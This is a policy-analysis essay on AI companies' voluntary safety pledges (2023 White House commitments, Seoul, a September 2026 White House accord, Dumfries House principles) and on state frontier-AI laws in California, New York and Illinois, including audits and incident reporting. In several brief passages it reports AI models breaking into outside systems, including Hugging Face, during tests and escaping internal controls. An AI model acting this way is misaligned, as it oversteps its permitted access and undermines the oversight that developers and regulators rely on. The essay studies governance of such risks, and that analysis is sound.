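Published AI safety commitments only partly meet the condition of outside inspection. Commerce Department officials can examine some companies' models before release, and Anthropic has an outside party review whether it followed its procedures. Neither arrangement sends experienced engineers into a laboratory with the authority to ask for anything and a common scale for rating what they find. The Toxics Release Inventory gave the public a consistent measure of emissions, but no equivalent register covers every AI developer's safety. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own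 reports, which is roughly how Responsible Care worked in its early years.

Sanctions are weaker still, because nobody can expel a company from its own safety framework, and a company that loosens its thresholds doesn't pay more for insurance. The laws that now require frameworks add some penalties, but voluntary promises that go beyond legal requirements depend on publicity and objections from staff for enforcement. A false statement about safeguards might count as deception, as a false privacy policy can, but it would be hard to accuse a company of deception if it openly amended its policy before departing from it.

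AI companies share some exposure to one another's accidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the incident became an argument for regulating every developer. Chemical companies had the same kind of exposure, and it gives AI companies as much reason to manage public opinion as to improve safety. No equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes Anthropic or Google pay when a rival's model causes a disaster. If one did, each company would have a direct financial interest in the others' safeguards and would probably want to inspect them.

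Two other features of nuclear power affect whether AI companies could copy INPO. King and Lenox note that INPO had few companies to supervise and that government regulation had reduced competition between them. A utility in Ohio could show its control room to an engineer from Georgia without losing customers. The most advanced AI also comes from a few companies, but they compete for the same customers and researchers, and their methods are among their most valuable secrets, so they are unlikely to let rivals' staff inspect their work. An industry standards body for AI would need inspectors who understand the technology and do not work for a competitor, but most of the people with that knowledge work for the companies or recently did.

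## Pledges signed with governments while bills were pending

The advertisers wrote their privacy code themselves, and the FTC could only praise it or ask Congress for a law. Since 2023, the largest AI companies have made some of their promises directly to governments, so an official who might have pressed for a law now has a stake in the voluntary alternative.

A signed pledge could take the place of a statute. An accident or scandal creates demand for action, and officials can announce a pledge within weeks. The pledge addresses some of the same issues as the pending bills, so legislators who dislike those bills can suggest waiting to see how it works. If the legislature waits until public attention has moved on, no law passes and nobody has to vote against one. But the pledge caused that outcome only if a law had a real chance of passing and the pledge changed the mind of someone who could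 have passed it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, but the pledge included no deadline for those regulations.

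The pledge was also narrower than the publicity suggested. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company whose models stayed below that level had no obligations under it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first thorough check on compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the wording of the eight commitments to create 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, producing 480 scores. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

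The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | What the companies could show |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
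| Share information about risks | All 16 had joined a forum for it, but only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Protect model weights | Average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34.4%, with eight companies at zero |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Average of 92.2% |
| Report publicly on models | All 16 described capabilities, and all but Apple described inappropriate uses |
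| Research risks to society | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | No company showed support for efforts to help citizens understand AI |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. The paper's abstract gives the average score for protecting weights as 17%, while its results section gives 22.9%. The companies' individual scores average to the lower figure.

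A zero in this study means that a company published no adequate evidence, not that it broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason to keep its methods secret. Other scores were too generous. Half the companies did not make models that generate sound or images, so they satisfied the commitment to mark such content without doing anything. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point on protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

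The scores are poor evidence of whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. Every company described what its models could do, but companies advertise that anyway. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. Scores were high for published descriptions and low for internal security, but this is weak support for the prediction that companies accept the burdens officials can see and avoid those they cannot. The study counted only published evidence, so it would probably have found that pattern even if every company protected its weights perfectly.

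The White House obtained public promises but created no mechanism for monitoring them, which Wang and colleagues identify as the main design flaw. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

The 2023 pledge probably did not displace a federal law. Congress was far from agreeing on a bill, and three months later the administration that accepted the pledge issued an executive order with some mandatory requirements. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments. The stopgap outlasted some of the binding rules that followed it, perhaps partly because keeping a pledge on the books demands so little of a company.

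### A deadline at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Four more companies joined later.

METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks suggests that about three-fifths of the signatories have produced the main document they promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so the pledge can explain nine at most. Some of those nine companies may have expected to need one for European law anyway. Even so, this is better evidence of an effect than anything from 2023, because outsiders could see whether a company had published a framework by a certain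 date. It is much harder for them to check whether a company keeps its promise to hold back a dangerous model.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

By August 2026, American officials and companies were negotiating over rules for the most capable models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* on a White House meeting that month with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and on smaller laboratories' discontent. Pressure grew as several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration demanding compulsory tests and outside reviews for the most advanced models. The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and France did not sign, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

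Eight days later, Trump hosted more than 30 people from the industry at the White House. Six of them signed a document with him: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, although it develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. This matters because voluntary programmes have reduced support for laws most when nearly the whole industry took part.

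Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The date, signatories and terms are the same, so these are two names for one agreement. The second name probably reflects an order Trump signed the same day, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

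The text is less than 400 words long. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, is to set up four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
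- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Toward the end, the text raises the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*). The signatories then commit to the four layers whether or not a law requires them.

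The accord provides stronger oversight within the company than the 2023 commitments did. A board committee that receives an outside auditor's findings directly is harder for managers to ignore than a safety team that reports to them. But none of the four layers sends those findings to the government or the public. The accord sets no danger threshold at which a company must stop, and each company chooses its own auditor. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement created no new regulatory requirements.

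Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Asked about misuse of the models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with it. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he left out the FTC. The FTC has the most obvious power over broken corporate promises, as its privacy cases showed.

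### Would the Warner bill have passed?

On the day of the White House signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would have provided for access to AI models 45 days before their release. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it within hours of the signing. Critics of voluntary pledges could readily cite this timing in support of their case.

The sequence is much less telling because Warner was asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote as long as no senator objects. Senators use it for uncontroversial business, but also to force a colleague to object in public. Cruz had favoured light regulation of AI for years and could have objected just as easily if the companies had signed nothing.

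After the objection, Warner could still take the bill through a committee and then to the floor, where a contested bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate. It would then have had to pass the House, whose Speaker, Mike Johnson, attended the White House meeting. Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, and called consensus "elusive". After that, the bill would have needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

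Trump had made his opposition clear before the signing, promising earlier that day that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also spoke in favour of working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Since Trump's opposition came first, the accord can't have caused it. More likely, his opposition led to the accord, because a president who rejects legislation but faces public alarm needs something else to announce.

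So the accord was probably not why Warner's bill failed that day. The earlier numerical example of forestalling supports the same conclusion. In that example, a law was worth 100 to the public and cost 30 to campaign for. If the campaign's chance of success falls to 30%, its expected benefit is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which equals its cost. Below 30%, a company does not have to promise anything to prevent the law. The Warner bill's chances in September 2026 looked well under 30%, so companies thinking only of that bill had no reason to sign.

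The companies may have been thinking of later bills. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and a different Congress might have been much keener to legislate. A good relationship with the president is also valuable to companies that sell to the government and need permits for data centres. Signing may also have required little new of them, since Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had previously promised to. This fits the prediction that a company seeking credibility will promise what it would have done anyway, but a careful company would also find the accord easy to sign.

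Another set of agreements is a closer substitute for Warner's bill. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda by 2024 that let the government's AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. The Commerce Department's testing agreements of May 2026 added Google, Microsoft and xAI. A senator arguing that a statutory access rule is unnecessary can cite those five companies' agreements more convincingly than an accord with no terms on when outsiders see a model. The bill would have added a fixed period of 45 days and a duty that a company could not drop.

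Evidence that the accord itself had displaced legislation would have to come from later decisions. For example, a committee chair might postpone a hearing until the first audits are complete, or an undecided senator might cite the accord as a reason for voting no. Even then, investigators would have to ask whether the senator was really undecided, since the promise might be only an excuse, as with the European officials whom Wagner criticized.

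### A first step, or a reason to wait

Defenders of the accord compare it with the likely alternative, no federal action. If no law was available, even a weak promise is an improvement, and the companies could begin work on it immediately. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

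Zuckerberg told reporters that the pledge was "a start". Amodei said much the same and added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. This difference matters for the substitution argument because a pledge is easier to cite as a reason against further rules when an official treats it as the solution than when its signatories call it a beginning.

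The other main argument for voluntary measures is flexibility. Companies can try different methods and aim for more than the legal minimum. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Johnson's remark about the task force's report lends the argument some support, because a statute based on that report might have become outdated just as quickly.

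Rapid technical change is a stronger argument against codifying some rules than others. A law that specified a particular test for dangerous capabilities could be out of date within a year. The accord's four layers contain nothing that specific. Congress could require every frontier developer to have an external auditor and a board committee, and that requirement would still make sense after several generations of models. The accord's steps are about as safe to codify as any AI rule could be, so the pace of change is a poor reason to leave them voluntary.

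Critics mostly objected to the lack of consequences. French lawyer Eric Barbry asked in an interview with AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He thought the audit was the strongest tool in the accord, but that even this would not prevent incidents. He also argued that companies cannot simply ignore a voluntary code, especially when calls for regulation are growing louder. Together, his points imply that the accord depends on continued public pressure, which a successful pledge might reduce.

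Musk remarked that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". This describes the regular meetings better than the audits, which outsiders are supposed to carry out. The objection is also less serious than it sounds, since nuclear operators review one another's plants with apparent success. However, a bad review has consequences for a nuclear operator, while an AI company with a bad audit has to explain itself to its own board.

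Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the whole approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), published shortly before the accord, is milder. It accepts that soft law, meaning rules without legal force, can be useful for a time, but warns against "a decade of voluntary commitments" with no enforceable accountability at the end. The 2023 commitments support that worry. Their signatories expected regulation to replace them, but three years later the companies signed another pledge that mentioned legislation as something for the future.

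In early December, the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators that will check the controls are due by 31 December 2026, a month before the controls themselves. The controls and the board committees are due by 31 January 2027. It is unknown whether a company that misses a deadline will face any penalty.

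Deadlines make the accord easier to check, as they did for the Seoul commitments, provided the companies announce what they have done. One deadline falls before a new Congress, led by Democrats, takes office in early January, and the other falls after. This may be a coincidence, since both are at the end of a month, which is an ordinary choice for a deadline. Either way, companies that meet them will have something to show the new committees when hearings begin.

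### The Dumfries House Principles

In the same week, several developers signed a pledge in Britain. King Charles III had invited people from the industry to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the pledge's ten principles from the talks that followed. The signatories, who include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, promise to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control of it and to protect the environment. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity.

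LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The principles resemble the value statements of 2018 more than the September accord, because an auditor could not tell from their wording what to look for. Microsoft signed the principles after staying out of the accord, which would have required it to have an external evaluator and a board committee.

The King could not offer lighter regulation in return, because the British government, not the monarch, has the power to decide what Parliament legislates. A few days before the signing, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for global cooperation on governing AI and warned that the technology was reaching a "tipping point".

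## How company frameworks became the model for legislation

The White House accord left legislation for later, but several states had already acted. By September 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been publishing frameworks voluntarily since 2023 and 2024, so the states were requiring something the leading companies already did.

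### From a policy to a statute

California took three attempts to pass a law. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, began with an outline bill in 2023. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office, says the bill would have made AI laboratories "practice responsible scaling". They would have had to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any dangers they found. METR and Anthropic used the same term for their voluntary threshold policies.

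Senator Scott Wiener's full bill, SB 1047, followed in 2024 and required developers to write a "safety and security protocol". Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". That was a fair description of the protocol, but no company had voluntarily accepted the bill's penalties, which were tied to the cost of training a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September.

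The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turns a type of company policy into a legal duty. It defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", a definition that would also fit Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy. It requires each large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish such a framework, and it lets the state fine a company that breaks its own framework.

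The ten topics that a framework must cover also resemble those in company policies. They include capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, security for model weights, internal governance and procedures for updating the framework. The thresholds may have several tiers, like OpenAI's High and Critical levels. Developers can keep much of their existing paperwork, because the law lets them put the required test summaries in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model.

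The legislature acknowledged that the bill drew on company frameworks. Its findings describe published frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily, but add that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. The companies did not write the bill, however. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as its sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented the bill as enacting the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened.

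### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) went well beyond publication.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety document | A protocol written before training begins, detailed enough for an outsider to check | A published framework on ten topics |
| Who decides how much risk is too much | The state, by banning the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | The company, by writing its own thresholds |
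| Shutdown | The company must be able to shut a model down promptly | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the framework must describe the company's use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
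| Liability | The attorney general could seek damages, and the quality of the protocol would count as evidence of care | No new liability |

The biggest change is in the second row. Under SB 1047, a company could have followed its protocol perfectly and still broken the law by releasing a model that a court found unreasonably risky. Under SB 53, a company that sets a high threshold for danger, explains it honestly and keeps to it has complied. SB 53 lets the state punish a company for breaking a promise in its framework to hold back a dangerous model, but it does not require the company to make that promise.

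The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, but only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 allows a fine as soon as a company misses a report or departs from its framework, even if nobody is hurt. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

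SB 53 defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did, and the difference has already mattered. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047's test covered any critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would probably have met that test, and OpenAI would then have had to tell the attorney general within three days.

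Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. OpenAI's requests included stronger security requirements throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

### The argument from immature science

Anthropic submitted the most detailed comments of any company on SB 1047. On 23 July 2024, it told the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it (Anthropic, 2024). The company agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation was needed. But it objected to letting the state decide what a good protocol contains, because researchers were still working out which safety practices were best.

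Anthropic offered its experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy as a reason to require every large developer to have a protocol, but not to dictate the contents. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, the first of its kind, yet they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a new state agency with no experience of building models would probably do worse and might lock the industry into poor practices. But it also wrote that the policy had proved effective and a reasonable burden over two launches.

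Anthropic proposed deterrence in place of detailed rules. Companies would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but could decide what went into it. If a company's protocol fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic called this liability the core of its proposal.

Legislators made many of the changes. The version that passed had no Frontier Model Division, the new agency Anthropic had objected to, although another state agency and a new board took over some of its powers. Legislators also removed section 22605, on uniform pricing, and made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh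 its costs", though Anthropic was not certain.

This is better evidence of influence than in most of the ethics-washing cases, because it includes a dated request, a change to a bill's text and the company's own account of what it got. Other companies and groups also pressed for amendments, so Anthropic may not have been decisive on any of them.

Some of Anthropic's requests that legislators refused in 2024 match SB 53's later terms. Anthropic asked for 15 days to report an incident, and SB 53 allows 15 days. It wanted whistleblower rules that left out contractors, and SB 53's main protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. It also wanted to drop identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and SB 53 has none. But Wiener had a strong reason to make the bill lighter whatever Anthropic wanted, because he needed Newsom's signature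 after one veto.

SB 53 also left out the new liability that Anthropic had called the core of its own proposal. In the August letter, Anthropic had said that any law needed three elements, one of which was incentives to make safety plans effective. It warned that with transparency alone, a company could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 is mostly a transparency law, and its fines do little to fix this because a company with a weak framework has less to violate. Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway, praising its disclosure requirements and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill, SB 1047, which it had described less harshly to Newsom at the time.

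Immature science, like the pace of technical change, is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute. It has little bearing on whether a company should report an accident within three days or fifteen. Anthropic argued instead that a short deadline would distract people still dealing with the incident. Immature science is also not a good reason to reject an audit of whether a company followed its own rules, since an auditor can check that without knowing which rules are best.

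In August 2024, Anthropic also wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, or between August 2026 and August 2027. A company using immature science only as an excuse to oppose such rules would have had good reason not to give a date. Anthropic's support in 2026 for an Illinois bill with compulsory audits suggests that its position has moved, although the bill still lets the company decide what its framework contains. Its position on laws that specify the contents will be a better test of whether the argument was sincere.

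### Existing promises as a reason for a lighter duty

Wiener cited the companies' promises as a reason to pass SB 1047, while OpenAI cited some of the same promises in opposing it. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most capable models because the risks concerned national security. Its evidence of federal progress included the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained in 2023, President Biden's executive order, and several bills in Congress.

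In the letter, OpenAI says it had "signed on to" the executive order, which it describes as including voluntary commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and the commitments came three months before this one. The wording makes a pledge that companies could abandon without a fine sound more like federal regulation. OpenAI also wrote that these provisions "reinforced our existing practices", which supports the suspicion that the pledge required little new of its signatories.

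Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. A day after OpenAI's letter, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) also urged a veto, arguing that the requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts.

Both supporters and opponents of a law can cite a company's existing promise, because the promise reduces both the burden the law would add and its benefit. If a company already tests its models for dangerous abilities, a law requiring those tests will create little extra work for it, and will also change little as long as the company keeps testing. The law's main effect is to prevent the company from stopping. Opponents who rely on existing promises therefore need to explain why companies should remain free to abandon them. OpenAI's answer was that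 the federal government has better expertise, which is a reasonable argument about who should write the rules but doesn't make a pledge equivalent to a rule.

OpenAI went further the next year, while SB 53 was before the legislature. In a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, its chief global affairs officer asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced it would sign the Code, and it already had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lehane argued that federal testers have access to sensitive information and security expertise that a state cannot match.

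The letter is the clearest case of a company using an existing commitment to seek exemption from a new duty. Its wording would have exempted a company from California's duty to publish a framework once the company signed an agreement to let federal officials test its models, even though the public might learn nothing from the tests. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a newsletter post from nomadsvagabonds, called the request regulatory arbitrage, meaning an attempt to choose the most convenient regulator.

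The law that passed offers a much narrower option, which covers only incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules, but breaking the federal standard counts as breaking the state law. The developer must still publish a framework. The EU Code does not qualify because it is not federal, and a private agreement with a federal agency probably doesn't either.

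### What New York, Illinois and the European Union added

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois copied it closely.

New York had started from a stricter position. In June 2025, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

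Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to change it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law, according to the law firm DWT's guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They removed the ban on release and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The new text is more specific about which documents a company must publish, but it lets the company decide what counts as too dangerous.

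The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and can write further rules without new legislation. California did not give its agency such broad power. If the New York office uses this power, it could become the first state body to add detail that no company framework contains.

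Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The paper also reports that New York had removed an audit requirement during months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

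The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate sent forward requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report on material departures from the law's requirements and on the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

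Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, while several technology associations opposed it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal. This objection repeats the earlier argument that the science is immature, but the audit requirement depends less on the science. The NYU center answers that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit checks only whether a company followed its own framework.

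The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, under which the government makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. The audit's limited scope will make it easier for companies that write vaguely. An auditor can easily check a promise to run a named test before every release, but a company cannot break a statement that it "may" consult outside experts, which the NYU center gives as an example of current wording. Websites similarly had less to fear from the FTC if their privacy policies promised little. SB 1047 had dealt with this problem by requiring protocols specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them, a requirement Illinois left out when it brought back the audit.

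The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the duties the AI Act already imposes on makers of general-purpose models. A company that refuses to sign must satisfy the Act by some other means. Under the safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories write a framework, decide what level of risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. They send the framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

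The Code requires a company to hold back a model under conditions that the company helps define, a duty the three state laws lack. It also lets a regulator see the company's reasoning directly. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining makers of general-purpose models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework suggests that the European and Californian rules are similar enough for one company document to address both.

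### Federal preemption

A federal statute can override state laws on the same matter, either because Congress says so or because a court finds the two conflict. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but can direct federal agencies to challenge it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In 2026, Trump's National Policy Framework for AI called for overriding state laws on AI development, and DWT thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. Congress has not passed a general statute overriding such laws.

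Company practice matters in this dispute because anyone who wants to replace state laws needs a substitute. Federal officials have few tested rules of their own for the most capable models, but they have company frameworks, testing agreements and now the September accord. OpenAI (2025) argued publicly for national standards in place of a "patchwork of state rules". *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) reports that a year later the company was backing "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national framework.

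The states have copied one another, which weakens the complaint that their laws form a patchwork. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will sell their models in all three states. The laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, a threshold for computing power and nearly the same list of framework topics. Developers still face different agencies and deadlines, but not contradictory ideas of what a safe model is.

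A national law could adopt that shared text and either let states add to it or forbid additions. If it forbade them, a state could not respond to another breach like the Hugging Face one by widening its definition of an incident, and Illinois could lose its audit requirement if Congress did not include one. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws, so it has to be judged partly by what it would stop states from doing.

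Illinois has tried to protect its audit requirement by letting developers follow a federal standard in place of the state law only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict. This condition helps if a federal agency issues weak guidance and companies want Illinois to accept it. It would not protect the requirement if Congress passed a statute expressly overriding the Illinois law.

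### A ceiling or a starting point

On one reading of this history, writing company frameworks into law has let companies decide how far regulation can go. The duties that SB 53 kept from SB 1047 were mostly things leading companies already did, such as publishing a framework and summarizing tests. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the audit and the liability provisions. New York then replaced its own ban with the California text. Under these laws, a company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so the company still controls part of what the state enforces.

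On the other reading, the laws turned promises that companies could break freely into legal duties, and the companies' frameworks gave legislators a model they knew was workable. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that some developers had no framework at all and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. California law now provides a remedy for both problems. Legislators have also gone beyond what they copied. New York cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours, a period Anthropic had called impractically short two years earlier, and Illinois added an audit requirement, which Anthropic supported.

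Whether the frameworks helped or hurt regulation depends on what would have happened without them. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and an equally strong bill would have needed his signature too. SB 53 is clearly better than having no state law in 2025. The frameworks could still have done harm if they helped persuade Newsom that SB 1047 was unnecessary. The company letters show that opponents made this kind of argument, but not that he accepted it.

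The evidence favours the second reading for procedure and the first for substance. States have steadily added to what companies must report and who checks it, but all three still let developers write their own limits on releasing models. The NYU center wants other states to set such limits by defining what makes a framework adequate. This is harder than adding reporting and checking requirements because experts still disagree about how to measure safety.

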